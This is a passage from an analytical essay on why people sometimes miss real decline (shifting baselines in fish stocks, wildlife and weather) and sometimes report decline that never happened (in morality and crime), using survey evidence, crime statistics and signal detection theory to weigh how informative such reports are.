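Judgments of strangers' morality usually meet all of these conditions. Nobody tells the teacher whether a remark was really an insult. A skipper can weigh his catch exactly, but he has no such measure of whether it was a "good" day or how many fish remain in the sea.

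Even in these conditions, the effect may depend on what people are judging. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, note that Devine and colleagues found it in judgments of women's bodies but not men's, which would be unexpected if it were a general rule of perception. The result for women is also less secure than it first seemed. In the original study of 419 young women, those who saw more and more thin bodies became more likely to call a borderline body overweight. Clearer Thinking repeated the study with 201 women and found no significant effect. This isn't strong evidence against the original result, because both studies showed very few bodies of the size that people found hard to classify, and the smaller study could easily have missed a real effect.

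Albrecht and Spektor also describe a later experiment by Levari in which the widening shrank or disappeared when he added more extreme examples to the rare category. This suggests that people judge a borderline case partly by comparing it with the most extreme cases they have seen. If so, news of a few terrible crimes might keep people from treating rudeness as a serious wrong, and a harbour-wall photograph of an enormous old catch might stop a skipper from calling 60 kilograms a good day's catch.

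These experiments all took about an hour, while shifting baselines and moral complaints develop over decades. Albrecht and Spektor say it isn't clear whether the changes last or merely reflect what people have just seen. If the changes fade by the next morning, they explain little about how a community forgets that it once had paddlefish.

### Defining deviancy down, and up

Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a sociologist and Democratic senator from New York, made a similar argument about whole societies twenty-five years before Levari's experiments. His *Defining Deviancy Down* (1993) starts from an idea of Émile Durkheim, a founder of sociology. Durkheim imagined a society of saints, which would have no crimes as we know them, but where small faults would cause the same scandal as crimes do elsewhere. In 1965, the sociologist Kai Erikson extended this idea, arguing that the number of offenders a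 community can recognise stays roughly stable, partly because it has only so many police officers, judges and cells.

Moynihan argued that deviant behaviour in America had risen above this level, so Americans had stopped treating much of it as deviant. He distinguished three motives. Some people meant well, such as the reformers who emptied the mental hospitals. New York's mental hospitals held 93,314 adults in 1955 and 11,363 in 1992, but the government built fewer than a quarter of the community centres meant to replace such hospitals nationwide, and some former patients ended up sleeping in doorways. Others benefited from treating a problem as normal, which is how he explained official acceptance of single-parent families. He thought people were in denial about violent crime.

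His best-known example is the St. Valentine's Day Massacre of 1929, when Chicago gangsters killed seven others. It shocked the country and became a legend. By the early 1990s, according to the political scientist James Q. Wilson, whom he quotes, Los Angeles had the equivalent every weekend, and such killings got a few paragraphs on an inside page.

This is good evidence that murder had become less newsworthy, but not that people had failed to notice the increase. Moynihan himself says that crime was sometimes at or near the top of the public's concerns in opinion polls. He objects that nobody did much about it, and people can be passive about a problem they see clearly. His examples are more about what Americans would tolerate than what they perceived.

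He also complained of decline, ending his essay with the "manifest decline of the American civic order". He thought this decline was plain to see but that most people had stopped seeing it. He was right that violent crime had risen over the previous thirty years, but he was writing near its peak. A reader who took his essay as a forecast would not have expected the fall that followed.

The columnist Charles Krauthammer replied later that year with an essay called "Defining Deviancy Up". He largely agreed with Moynihan. Christian Research Institute's *Defining Deviancy Down* (1993) quotes him calling Moynihan's point "powerful" and blaming the "moral deregulation of the 1960s" for an explosion of deviancy. But he thought the opposite was also happening, with people beginning to treat ordinary middle-class life as deviant. His examples included broad definitions of child abuse and date rape.

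The two essays look like the two halves of Levari's experiments, in which a category narrowed when its members became more common and widened when they became rarer. But Levari's results would support Krauthammer only if child abuse and date rape had become rarer, and he would have needed records to show that. People might also have widened these definitions because they had learned more about the harm. Levari and colleagues take no position on whether such expansions are good or bad.

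If people judged all wrongdoing on a single scale, a wave of murders should have made lesser offences look trivial, yet Krauthammer thought people were becoming stricter about lesser offences during the same years. People may judge each kind of behaviour on its own scale, or different people may have been changing different definitions. Moynihan leans towards the second view when he says that liberals watch for redefinitions that are unjust to individuals, and conservatives for ones that weaken standards. He also says the process "adjusts upwards and downwards". Unless someone can predict which way it will adjust, and for which behaviour, the process can explain any change in public attitudes after the fact.

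### Remembering too little and too much

The same difficulty arises with memory. Suppose a bay held 100 fish when a man was young and holds 60 now. If he has personal amnesia, he thinks there were always about 60 and reports no decline. If his memory inflates the past, he might recall 130 and report a fall of 54%. He can't make both mistakes about the same fish in the same year. A theory that allows either mistake would fit any answer from no decline to 54%, including the correct answer of 40%.

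A theory that predicts both errors therefore needs a rule for when each occurs. The early-life baseline provides a simple one, which is that people should be roughly right about changes they lived through and ignorant of earlier ones. Under this rule, personal amnesia should be rare, which fits what Jones and colleagues found in south-east England, though their sample included many birdwatchers. But the rule doesn't predict that people will exaggerate changes they lived through, and the Queensland fishers did so when they recalled their typical catches.

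But a person can both exaggerate a recent decline and be unaware of an earlier one. In the bay with three generations, the last generation saw stocks fall by 26%. If their memories inflate past stocks by 0.65% for each year that has passed, as the Queensland fishers' memories of typical catches did, they will report a fall of 38%. Someone who compares that with a thirty-year record will conclude that they are declinists, and someone who compares it with a ninety-year record, which shows a fall of 60%, will conclude that their baseline has shifted. Both conclusions would be right, but the two errors have different causes. The fishers exaggerate the recent fall because of how they remember large catches, and they miss the earlier loss because it happened before their time.

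## Which goods, domains and timescales each bias governs

Most of the evidence for shifting baselines comes from studies of fish, birds and weather, and most of the evidence for declinism comes from studies of kindness and honesty. The two groups of researchers also studied different situations, so this contrast may not mean that people underestimate decline in nature and exaggerate it in morals. Nearly all the ecological studies come from places where nature was getting worse, so hardly anyone there could report a decline that hadn't happened. Mastroianni and Gilbert studied qualities whose ratings had stayed level, so if the ratings are right, there was no decline for anyone to miss.

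The rule also has exceptions in both the natural and moral domains. Fishers in Queensland overstated their typical past catches, which would exaggerate any decline. Tour guides and fishers in Golfo Dulce thought turtles had increased, although they weren't seeing more of them than before. In the moral domain, most Americans recognised that the treatment of black people had improved. If people perceive changes in fish and kindness differently, the reason must be more specific than one being natural and the other moral.

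### Things people can count

One difference between wildlife and kindness is that people can check their impressions of wildlife against counts, which seems to help those who do. The British reserve managers in Jones's study, who could look up past bird numbers, showed no clear sign of shifting baselines. People who judge the kindness of strangers have no counts to check, and they report a decline that the polls don't show.

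Crime is the best case against this idea. The United States measures it through police records collected by the FBI and through the National Crime Victimization Survey, which includes crimes that victims never reported. In most years, the polling firm Gallup also asks Americans whether there is more or less crime than a year ago, nationally and in their own area.

Both counts show a large long-term fall. USAFacts' *Is crime in the US going up or down?* (2026) reports that police-recorded crime per person fell between 2005 and 2025, by 33% for violent crime and 56% for property crime. Violent crime has fallen in all but six years since 1991. Yet *Perception and Reality* (Lopez and Graham, 2026) found that in polls from 2005 to 2024, an average of 69% of Americans said national crime had risen in the past year.

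The table compares the latest full year of crime data with the year before. The victimization figures come from *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026).

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime except simple assault, per 1,000 people (survey) | 9.9 | 7.4 | −25% |
| Property crime, per 1,000 households (survey) | 138.0 | 111.2 | −19% |
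| Violent crime, per 100,000 people (police) | 362.9 | 327.6 | −9.7% |
| Property crime, per 100,000 people (police) | 1,761.1 | 1,534.8 | −12.8% |

If the survey figures include simple assault, the most common violent crime, the fall in violence is smaller and not statistically significant. Property crime clearly fell in both sources. But *Americans' Perceptions Of Crime Are Starting to Reflect Reality* (Asher, 2026) reports that 46% of Americans still said in a November 2026 poll that national crime had risen over the past year, the lowest share since 2001. Complete records for 2026 don't exist yet, but Asher, a crime analyst, says every sign is that crime has kept falling.

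Asher points out that the poll doesn't define crime, so one person may be thinking of murder and another of thefts from cars. This could explain wrong answers in a year when murder rose and theft fell, but it is a weak explanation now because both have been falling quickly.

A count therefore doesn't prevent false alarms if most people never hear of it, and it may not help those who do unless they believe it. The reserve managers had a bird count for their own reserve and needed it for their work, but few people need to know the national burglary rate.

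### Direct experience and the news

People might judge things well when they see them for themselves but badly when they only hear about them. Beliefs about crime provide some support for this. Lopez and Graham found that the share of people who thought crime had risen was about 20 percentage points lower when they were asked about their own area than about the country. In 2025, Gallup found that 30% thought local crime had risen, down from 49% the year before.

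A gap of this kind doesn't have to involve a mistake. If crime rose steeply in a few big cities and fell slightly everywhere else, most people could correctly say that it had risen nationally and fallen at home. But national crime was falling in nearly all these years, so people's answers about the national trend were usually wrong.

People also see crime as worse elsewhere than in their own community when pollsters ask how bad it is rather than whether it has changed. In a survey of 113,000 voters in the 2026 midterm elections, very few said crime was a major problem in their own community, but most said it was one in big cities (Asher 2026, *What Midterm Voters Said About Crime*).

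Direct experience can cause errors too. In Lopez and Graham's analysis of about 7,500 people polled between 2009 and 2021, the odds of saying that national crime was up rose by about 30% for each additional type of crime that a respondent's household had suffered in the past year. A car theft tells a family something about crime in its own neighborhood, but hardly anything about crime nationwide.

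People judging their own area can also miss a real deterioration. Between 2019 and 2020, the national homicide rate rose by 31%, but the share of people who thought crime had risen in their area fell from 43% to 38%. Some of those who saw no local rise may have been right, since other crimes didn't all follow homicide. But even people thinking of homicide could easily have missed the increase. In a town with one homicide a year, a 31% rise means about one extra death every three years, which nobody could distinguish from chance by watching the town.

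Politics seems to affect people's answers about national crime more than personal experience or actual crime does. The Marshall Project (2025) reports that Republicans were more likely to believe crime was rising under Barack Obama and Joe Biden than under George W. Bush or Donald Trump, while Democrats showed the opposite pattern. Between 2024, Biden's last full year in office, and 2026, the share who said crime had increased dropped from 90% to 35% among Republicans and rose from 29% to 45% among Democrats.

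This makes the improvement in the 2026 poll less encouraging than it looks. Asher takes it as possible evidence that more accurate information is reaching the public, but Democrats became less accurate while crime was falling quickly. Republicans may have stopped blaming the government for crime once they approved of the government. If a Democrat wins the next presidential election, we'll learn more from whether Republicans' answers stay accurate than from their recent improvement.

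Lopez and Graham seem to disagree about the effect of politics, since they found no significant difference between the parties once they allowed for other factors. But their data combine years under Obama, Trump and Biden, so partisan swings in opposite directions would partly cancel out. They did find that people who approved of the president had 55% lower odds of saying national crime was up, though they point out that people might also approve of the president because they think crime is down.

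News can lead people to miss real decline or to see decline that isn't there, depending on what editors choose to report. In Harbin, Gao and colleagues found that people who learned about the local environment from state-run television answered about 8% fewer questions correctly about its past condition, other things being equal. The woman who thought the river had never been seriously polluted this century was one of them. American editors who report a lot of violent crime and Chinese broadcasters who praise a clean-up can mislead their audiences in opposite directions.

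Contact with nature didn't help Harbin residents much either. Those who said they touched, smelled and saw nature directly got about 7% more answers right, but that difference was within the margin of error. The length of each visit and the visitor's interest in nature predicted correct answers better.

The review *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* offers another rough test of whether daily exposure to the environment protects people from shifting baselines. If it does, farmers and fishers should differ less by age than the general public. Older people held the higher baseline in 43 of 50 clear results from farmers, fishers and similar workers, and in 12 of 14 from everyone else, which is 86% in both groups. These figures show only the direction of the difference, so farmers could still be more accurate than other people.

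A related idea is that people judge those they know fairly but are too gloomy about strangers. Mastroianni and Gilbert's results support this, but those of Sanbonmatsu and colleagues do not. Even if knowing someone does prevent false alarms about people, it can't explain judgments about rivers or rainfall.

### Heat that people stop mentioning

Weather is a good test of direct experience because everyone feels it and can judge it without the news. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, used Twitter posts to estimate how quickly people get used to unusual temperatures. They collected 2.18 billion posts from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016 and counted those about the weather.

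For each county and week of the year, they compared the temperature with the average for the same week in 1981–1990. Temperatures had since changed differently across places and seasons, so they could compare how people reacted to similar weather where it was new and where it had become common. Suppose two counties both have a March week that is 3°C colder than its 1981–1990 average. In one county this has never happened before, and in the other it has happened every year for the past six. If people post more about the cold in the first county, past exposure probably explains why.

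Moore and colleagues found that in the coldest quarter of their data, unusually cold weeks prompted extra posts about the weather, but not in places that had had such weeks for more than five years in a row. The results suggest that people judge the weather against what they experienced two to eight years earlier, with years two to four counting most. People seemed to get used to hot weather even faster, but this estimate is less certain because it relies on hot weeks with high humidity. When the researchers included drier places, the effect of heat became smaller and very uncertain.

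A baseline this recent could hide almost any amount of slow warming. If an area warms by 0.05°C a year, and people compare each year with the weather four years earlier, each year will seem 0.2°C too warm, even after eighty years, when the area has warmed by 4°C. Moore and colleagues applied their own baseline to 40 climate simulations that assumed high emissions. On average, 26% of years this century in the simulations were cooler than people would have expected.

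The researchers also tested whether people stopped mentioning extreme temperatures because these no longer bothered them, by measuring how positive or negative the wording was in posts that didn't mention the weather. People wrote more negatively during unusual cold and during humid heat, and still did so after five to ten years of exposure, long after they had stopped remarking on the temperature. So they seem to have come to see these temperatures as normal while still finding them unpleasant.

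However, people may notice a hot week without mentioning it. After five hot Augusts, a woman in Georgia may not post about the heat because her friends already know. The study measured what people thought worth posting, not whether they thought Augusts had become hotter. It is good evidence that people's idea of remarkable weather shifts within a few years, but weaker evidence that they fail to notice that the weather has changed.

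Moore and colleagues found that belief in climate change was related to how warm a county's weather was compared with the recent baseline, even after allowing for how much the county had warmed since the 1980s. They describe this as an initial result, but if it holds up, a few ordinary years could weaken people's belief in warming even while the trend continues.

Beliefs also affect what people remember of the weather. *Who remembers a hot summer or a cold winter?* (Howe, 2013) compared Americans' memories of recent seasons with local climate conditions. People who believed that global warming wasn't happening were less likely to say that the summer of 2010 had been warmer than normal, even after accounting for local climate and differences such as age. Respondents judged whether particular seasons were normal, so the survey doesn't show how well people judge trends over decades.

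Answers about crime and the weather look similarly partisan. People have much less excuse for disagreeing about the weather, which they feel directly, so direct experience evidently doesn't make their judgments neutral.

### Changes before and within memory

Another possible rule is that people notice changes they have lived through and miss earlier ones. This fits the case of the Yangtze paddlefish well, since most of the newer fishermen had never heard of it. The review of shifting baselines describes an Italian study by Veneroni and Fernandes in which the youngest generation of fishers named over 80% fewer depleted seabed species than the oldest. The youngest may have been right about changes during their own careers, but they knew little about earlier ones.

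Mastroianni and Gilbert's respondents likewise saw hardly any moral change before they were born. People who assume that nothing changed before their own time are wrong about the paddlefish, but they would be right about kindness if it has stayed level.

People can also form views about periods before their birth from stories, such as those about segregation or the virtues of Livy's ancestors. A story can correct someone's ignorance or convince them of a decline that never happened, depending on how accurate it is.

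The rule also fails for recent changes. Every adult was alive a year ago, but in most years most Americans have wrongly said that crime had risen since the year before. The weather study suggests that people's sense of what weather is remarkable shifts within a decade, although they could remember much further back if asked.

Haluza and Wagner (2025), in *The Drifting Baseline Syndrome*, surveyed 899 German-speaking people about changes in biodiversity. Younger participants were generally less likely to recognise a change, but this pattern didn't hold across all age groups. Haluza and Wagner propose that people's baselines drift up and down over time, instead of just falling from one generation to the next. This is plausible, but a single survey can't show it.

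### Gradual and sudden changes

People probably notice sudden changes more easily than slow ones, and there is some evidence for this. Lopez and Graham found that fear of crime and beliefs about crime usually don't follow the overall crime rate, but do respond to large shifts in homicide. Moore and colleagues think people may also be slower to get used to storms, floods and wildfires than to higher average temperatures, though they didn't test this.

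Homicide rose suddenly in 2020, but the share of people who thought local crime was up fell that year, as did the share who were afraid to walk alone near home at night. The pandemic may have contributed, since people who stay at home have less to fear from the street. Levari's students also widened what they called blue whether blue dots became less common suddenly or gradually.

The 1990s are only weak evidence for the opposite exception, a gradual change that people did notice. As crime fell, the share of Americans who said it had risen in the past year dropped from 89% in 1992 to 42% in 2001. Lopez and Graham describe these answers as generally tracking the level of crime, but the pollsters had asked about change. Crime was falling for most of the decade, so the correct answer was the same in 1995 as in 2000, yet most people got it wrong in 1995.

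Many people may have heard the question as "How bad is crime?" They might then have noticed that the streets were getting safer and still reported an increase, because the streets didn't feel safe yet. The same confusion could affect other polls about decline. Someone who thinks people are selfish may say that they are getting more selfish, without comparing the present with any particular year.

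Fear of crime is closer to a rating of the present, and it has fallen less than crime. In 1992, 44% of people said they would be afraid to walk alone at night somewhere near home, and 35% said so in 2024, the same as in 1968. The rate of violent crime in the victimization survey fell from about 80 to 23 per 1,000 people between 1993 and 2024, a drop of about 70%. According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (2025), violence that victims reported to the police followed a similar trend, so the fall doesn't depend on unreported crimes.

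This could be because people widened their idea of danger as serious danger became rarer, as Levari's experiments would suggest. But there are simpler explanations. For example, someone may avoid a dark underpass whether the chance of a robbery there is one in a thousand or one in three thousand, and that caution doesn't mean they are wrong about the trend.

Whether people notice a change seems to depend less on how sudden it is than on whether it stands out from ordinary variation where they are looking. A national rise in homicides is obvious in the national count but invisible in most towns. Similarly, a fisher whose catch normally varies by half from year to year would struggle to notice a 10% fall in one year.

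### When the environment improves

Crime has been falling, but many people think it is getting worse. The closest environmental equivalent would be a city whose air has become cleaner while its residents say it is getting dirtier. Testing for this would require comparing what residents said about the trend with air monitor readings from the same years. No known study has done this, so it would be a mistake to assume that people are as gloomy about clean air as they are about crime.

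The limited evidence on other environmental improvements doesn't suggest that people generally mistake them for decline. Most Harbin residents recognised the improvements there and, if anything, reported them too readily. But they lived beside the river and the new parks, and their television news was positive. People who live far away and mainly hear about spills might answer very differently.

Haluza and Wagner's participants reported declines in familiar groups such as fish and birds, but thought that microbial diversity was rising. Hardly anyone can observe microbial diversity, so their answers about microbes must have come from a general impression. We can't say whether the participants were wrong about any of these groups without comparing their answers with biological records.

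Researchers studying air quality should ask each resident about the air both near home and in the country as a whole. If people thought the air was improving near home but worsening elsewhere, the pattern would resemble the gap in beliefs about crime and suggest that news was responsible. If they thought it was worsening in both places, memory or rising standards would be more promising explanations. Researchers should also ask how people judge the air, because a driver in a city that has cut invisible pollution but not haze may have no way to notice the improvement.

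### Years, decades and lifetimes

None of these dividing lines is enough on its own to predict which bias applies. It helps most to know where people get their information about the present and how far back they have to look for a comparison. How far back they have to look has a different effect at each timescale.

People adapt over a few years, so they are more likely to miss a slow change they experience themselves, because each year looks much like the last few. But they can still wrongly see decline in things they hear about in the news. The crime polls cover a single year, which is too short for memories to fade much, so biased memory is unlikely to be the main reason for the wrong answers. Biased news and political loyalty are better explanations.

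Over decades, people have to rely on memory, which more often makes a decline look larger than smaller. At the rate measured in Queensland, people would overestimate a typical catch from three years ago by only about 2%, but one from forty years ago by 26%. Biased memory would also make moral decline look larger. But memory doesn't always exaggerate decline, as the people in Golfo Dulce showed.

People can adapt to a change within five years and still exaggerate how good things were forty years ago, because they are answering different questions. A woman of 60 who wonders whether this winter is unusually mild may think of the last few winters. If her grandson asks whether winters used to be colder, she may think of the snow when she was ten. So she can stop remarking on mild winters and still tell him, perhaps with some exaggeration, how much snow there used to be.

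When a change takes longer than a lifetime, nobody remembers how things were at the start, so people usually miss the change rather than exaggerate it. They can still learn about it from others, but they can also come to believe in declines that never happened in the same way.

In the table below, "years" means up to about ten years, and "decades" means a longer period within a person's own memory. The ratings measure how firm the evidence for the expected error is, so a well-replicated survey can still get a low rating if nobody checked its answers against a record.

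| Good | Timescale | Expected error | Evidence | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish and wildlife | Years | Unclear; some people see a recovery that isn't there | Bessesen and González-Suárez | Weak: 13 people answered twice |
| Fish and wildlife | Decades | Exaggerated decline in typical catches; no consistent error for birds | Thurstan and colleagues; Jones and colleagues | Moderate for catches |
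| Fish and wildlife | Beyond a lifetime | Miss | Turvey and colleagues | Fairly firm for the paddlefish, though it was lost within living memory |
| Temperature | Years | People stop remarking on unusual weather and may miss the trend | Moore and colleagues | Firm for cold weather and remarks; weak for perception |
| Climate | Decades | Younger people report less change, which may be correct for their own lifetimes | *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* | Weak: most studies had no detailed local records |
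| Droughts and floods | Beyond a lifetime | Miss, because each generation records what seems abnormal to it | *Archival and palaeoenvironmental documentation of extreme climate events reveals generational amnesia* | Suggestive |
| Improving rivers and parks | Years and decades | Mostly correct, with some people forgetting the earlier decline | Gao and colleagues | Moderate for one city |
| Improving rivers and parks | Beyond a lifetime | People may underestimate the improvement | No known test | Untested |
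| Improving air | Any | Unknown | No known test | Untested |
| National crime | Years | False alarm | Lopez and Graham; Asher | Firm for the United States |
| Local crime | Years | Fewer false alarms; may miss a rise in rare crimes | Lopez and Graham | Moderate: polls rarely have a matching local count |
| Crime | Decades or longer | Unknown; fear has fallen less than violence, but fear isn't a judgment of change | No known test | Untested |
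| Kindness and honesty | Years | Possible false alarm | Mastroianni and Gilbert | Weak: the result for 2016–2020 depends on which participants they exclude |
| Kindness and honesty | Decades | False alarm | Mastroianni and Gilbert | Firm that people report a decline; moderate that none occurred |
| Kindness and honesty | Beyond a lifetime | People see little change, which may be correct | Mastroianni and Gilbert; Transparent Replications | Firm that people say this; nobody has checked it against behaviour |

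## Whether two opposite biases make perception useless

If people often miss real decline and often report decline that never happened, it is tempting to stop listening to them. A sceptic could put the case like this:

1. When something really declines, people often fail to report it.
2. When nothing has declined, people often report a decline anyway.
3. So reports of decline tell us nothing, and neither does their absence.

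Both premises may well be true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. Suppose 300 of 1,000 local goods, such as trout streams and bus services, have really declined. If we know nothing else about a stream, we should put the chance that it has declined at 30%. We then ask a local resident whether it has declined. The table compares residents who nearly always complain with residents who complain less.

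| | Complain nearly always | Complain less often |
|---|---|---|
| Report a decline when it is real | 85% | 60% |
| Report a decline when there is none | 80% | 20% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.06 | 3 |
| Real declines among those reported | 255 of 815 | 180 of 320 |
| Chance of decline after a report | 31% | 56% |
| Real declines among those not reported | 45 of 185 | 120 of 680 |
| Chance of decline after no report | 24% | 18% |

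Residents in the right-hand column fit both premises, since they miss 40% of real declines and complain about a fifth of the goods that haven't declined. Yet a report of decline from one of them nearly doubles the chance that the stream has declined. A report from someone in the left-hand column is almost useless. But if these residents complain about nearly everything and one of them doesn't complain about the trout, that is weak evidence that the trout haven't declined.

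The sceptic would be right if people reported decline equally often whether or not it was real. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, whether they reported decline 80% of the time or 5%. But the sceptic has to show that the rate is the same in both cases, which doesn't follow from the premise that people make both kinds of mistake.

### Readiness to complain and ability to tell the difference

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of how people make yes-or-no judgments from unreliable evidence. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) explains it with a memory test. Someone studies 25 faces, then sees the same 25 again and says they recognise each one. They may remember every face, or they may remember none and always say "yes", so the researcher has to mix in some new faces to find out which.

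Wixted says that researchers still surprisingly often make the mistake of testing only one kind of item. Research on perceived decline has a similar gap, since ecologists have mostly tested for misses and psychologists for false alarms. We can't combine their results into a likelihood ratio, because they come from different people judging different things.

Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to tell two situations apart from their willingness to say "yes". In Wixted's example, one person recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly claims to recognise 16% of the new ones. Another recognises 98% of the old faces but wrongly claims to recognise half of the new ones. The second person's memory is equally good, but they give fewer correct answers overall, 74% against 84%, because they are more willing to say "yes".

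The usual measure of ability is d′, which equals z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate). The function z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 84% becomes about 1, 50% becomes 0 and 16% becomes about −1. Both people have a d′ of about 2, which means that old faces feel on average about two standard deviations more familiar than new ones.

The same measure works for fishing. Suppose two skippers each land 200 kilograms a day on average, but luck makes this vary between seasons with a standard deviation of 50. The gloomy one says fishing has got worse after any season that averages below 242 kilograms a day, while the easygoing one says so only after a season below 158. The table shows how informative each skipper's judgement is if the long-run average falls slightly, to 190 kilograms, or steeply, to 145. The prior chance of a fall is again 30%, and the last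 two columns are calculated from unrounded rates.

| Skipper | Average falls to | Complains after the fall | Complains if there is no fall | Chance of a fall after a complaint | Chance of a fall after no complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloomy | 190 kg | 85% | 80% | 31% | 24% |
| Gloomy | 145 kg | 97% | 80% | 34% | 5% |
| Easygoing | 190 kg | 26% | 20% | 36% | 28% |
| Easygoing | 145 kg | 60% | 20% | 56% | 18% |

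The two men are equally good at telling a poor bay from a rich one, each with a d′ of 0.2 for the small fall and 1.1 for the steep one. Both are poor at detecting the small fall because catches vary, not because of their psychology. Daw cites work by the fisheries researcher van Densen showing that this variation limits anyone's ability to see a trend.

If any decline would be steep, the gloomy man's complaints are still weak evidence of it, but his silence is very good evidence that there has been none. We could learn more from his complaints by asking how sure he is. If he says he is certain only after seasons below 158 kilograms, his confident complaints are as good evidence as his neighbour's ordinary ones.

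Declinism of this kind changes how readily a person complains. A shifting baseline can do more damage, because it can remove the ability to tell whether things have declined. Suppose the gloomy man complains about any season that isn't at least 42 kilograms better than the recent average. He will complain more often while catches are falling, but once they have settled at 145 kilograms he will complain in 80% of seasons, as he did when the average was 200. The sceptic would then be right that his complaints don't show whether catches have declined.

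### An offset and a slope

People also have some idea of how much things have changed. A simple way to describe their errors is:

perceived change = a + b × true change

The offset, a, is the change people perceive when nothing has changed. The slope, b, is how much more change they perceive for each extra point of real change. Someone with perfect perception has an offset of 0 and a slope of 1. Declinism makes the offset negative, and shifting baselines shrink the slope towards zero. The table shows what two groups would perceive.

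| True change | Perceived, if a = −10 and b = 0.5 | Perceived, if a = −20 and b = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| +20% | 0% | −20% |
| 0% | −10% | −20% |
| −20% | −20% | −20% |
| −40% | −30% | −20% |
| −60% | −40% | −20% |

A psychologist who asked the people in the middle column about the good that hadn't changed would find declinism, while an ecologist who asked them about the good that fell by 60% would find a shifting baseline. So a single offset and slope could produce both sets of findings if ecologists mostly study large losses and psychologists mostly study things that have stayed level. It can't explain everything, because the Queensland fishers' inflated memories of typical catches would exaggerate even a large decline.

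If a researcher happened to study only the good that fell by 20%, the people in the middle column would look perfectly accurate. They are also right on average, because the true and perceived changes both average −20%. But both points also hold for the people in the last column, who give the same answer whatever has happened. Opposite errors can cancel out and make the average correct even when people can't tell a ruined good from a thriving one.

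An offset is fairly easy to remove by comparing answers. In the middle column, people's answers about the goods that fell by 60% and 20% differ by 20 points, and they would do so whatever the offset was. With records for two goods, we could also correct the answers about a third. If people report a 10% fall in something we know is stable and a 30% fall in something we know fell by 40%, their offset is −10 and their slope is 0.5. If they then report a 25% fall in a third, unmeasured good, our best estimate is a real fall of 30%. Thurstan and colleagues similarly suggest that fisheries researchers could estimate how much fishers exaggerate and adjust the fishers' accounts to correct for it.

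We could compare groups or periods in the same way, but only if the offset is the same for both. With crime it clearly isn't, since Republicans and Democrats answer differently and each party's answers depend on who is president. The offset may also differ between periods, since BEAM predicts a larger one for recent decades than for earlier ones. So if people report a faster moral decline since 2010, we can't conclude that a real decline sped up.

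A small slope is harder to correct. If people perceive only a tenth of each real change, we have to multiply their answers by ten, which turns a random error of 5 points into one of 50. If the slope is zero, no correction can help, and we couldn't tell from the last column which of the five goods had been ruined.

### Why asking more people may not help

Asking more people helps if their errors are unrelated. The residents in the earlier example complain 85% of the time when a decline is real and 80% of the time when it isn't. If 1,000 of them judged the same stream independently, about 850 would complain after a real decline and about 800 otherwise. Chance would typically shift these totals by only a dozen or so, so the poll could easily detect the decline even though one resident's judgment is nearly useless.

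This depends on knowing that 800 complaints is the usual number, and on the residents not all making the same error. If they all read the same alarming newspaper story and it prompts an extra 50 people to complain, the poll will look just as it would after a real decline. Questioning 10,000 people wouldn't help, since the story would affect them in the same way.

Skippers who fish the same bay share its bad weather, so after one poor season, a hundred of them may know little more about the long-term trend than one does. Asking ten skippers in each of ten seasons would be better, because the weather would vary from season to season.

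In the linear model, adding respondents averages out their individual errors but does not change the offset and slope they share. If everyone has an offset of −10 points, a very large poll will give a very precise answer that is 10 points too pessimistic.

### What happens when people judge many changes

Estimating people's slope requires asking them about many changes of different sizes, preferably in both directions. *The accuracy of gist* (Vartanova, Eriksson and Strimling, 2025) did this for political and moral attitudes by reanalysing three studies in which a total of 2,236 Americans judged how public opinion had changed over several decades on subjects such as spanking children.

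Mastroianni and Jason Dana ran one of these studies, published in 2022. They asked people what percentage of Americans had held each of 51 attitudes in two different years. For 49 of the attitudes, the average estimate of the change differed significantly from the change in the polls. They concluded that people have little idea how attitudes have changed.

In the same data, Vartanova and colleagues also found that attitudes respondents thought had changed more had generally changed more in reality. The correlation between perceived and actual change was 0.71, and it was almost the same in the other two studies. Across all three studies, 70% of people who thought an attitude had changed got the direction right. The researchers also estimated a slope relating perceived to actual change for each person, and between 92% and 99% of these slopes were positive, depending on the study.

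People can be wrong about the size of nearly every change and still have a good idea of which changes were largest. But a positive slope between perceived and actual change is an easy standard to meet, since a slope of 0.05 would count. A high correlation doesn't show that the slope is large either. If people thought every change was a tenth of its real size, the correlation would be perfect. Some respondents may also have assumed that every attitude had become more liberal. If most had, these respondents would have done well without knowing about any particular issue.

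Respondents tended to underestimate the fastest changes, such as the growth in support for gay marriage, as we would expect from a slope below 1. They made more serious errors about gun laws and climate change. Vartanova and colleagues suggest that people may have inferred from mass shootings that support for gun laws had grown.

The results were worse in a study of the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic. Diep (2025), in *Perceiving Change in Uncertain Times*, asked 644 Americans how 13 aspects of society had changed over six months or a year from April 2020. Most got the direction of change right for five: depression, life satisfaction, explicit prejudice, charitable giving and religiosity. On the other eight, they did no better than chance or were mostly wrong. Their answers were pessimistic overall.

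Some respondents may have answered wrongly because they used a different baseline. Unemployment, for instance, peaked in April 2020 and fell over the following year, but a respondent comparing with 2019 could reasonably have said it had risen. The pandemic was also an unusually confusing time, so these results may not apply to slower changes in calmer years.

The attitude studies are good evidence that people's perceptions of social change carry some information. They don't measure the slope between actual and perceived change for kindness or honesty, which people may know less about. To estimate that slope, researchers would need independent records of several kinds of everyday behaviour, including some that had improved and some that had got worse.

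### Questions that recover more information

Researchers can ask people about two periods separately, as in the English bird studies, instead of asking about a trend. They can then check each answer against a count. Asking this way also gives people less opportunity to answer a question about change by saying how bad things are now.

But asking about two dates separately doesn't remove a bias in people's sense of change. Vartanova and colleagues compared studies that asked for percentages at two dates with one that asked directly about the trend, and the average answers correlated at 0.92 or above. They suspect that people asked about two dates start with their idea of the present and adjust it by their general sense of change. If so, their answer about 2000 partly reflects any bias in that sense.

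Another option is a test in which people see two items and pick the one that fits better. Wixted recommends such tests because a general readiness to say "yes" has no effect on the result. Instead of asking whether the sparrow has declined, a researcher could ask whether the sparrow or the wood pigeon has declined more, so that even a resident who thinks everything is going downhill would have to pick one.

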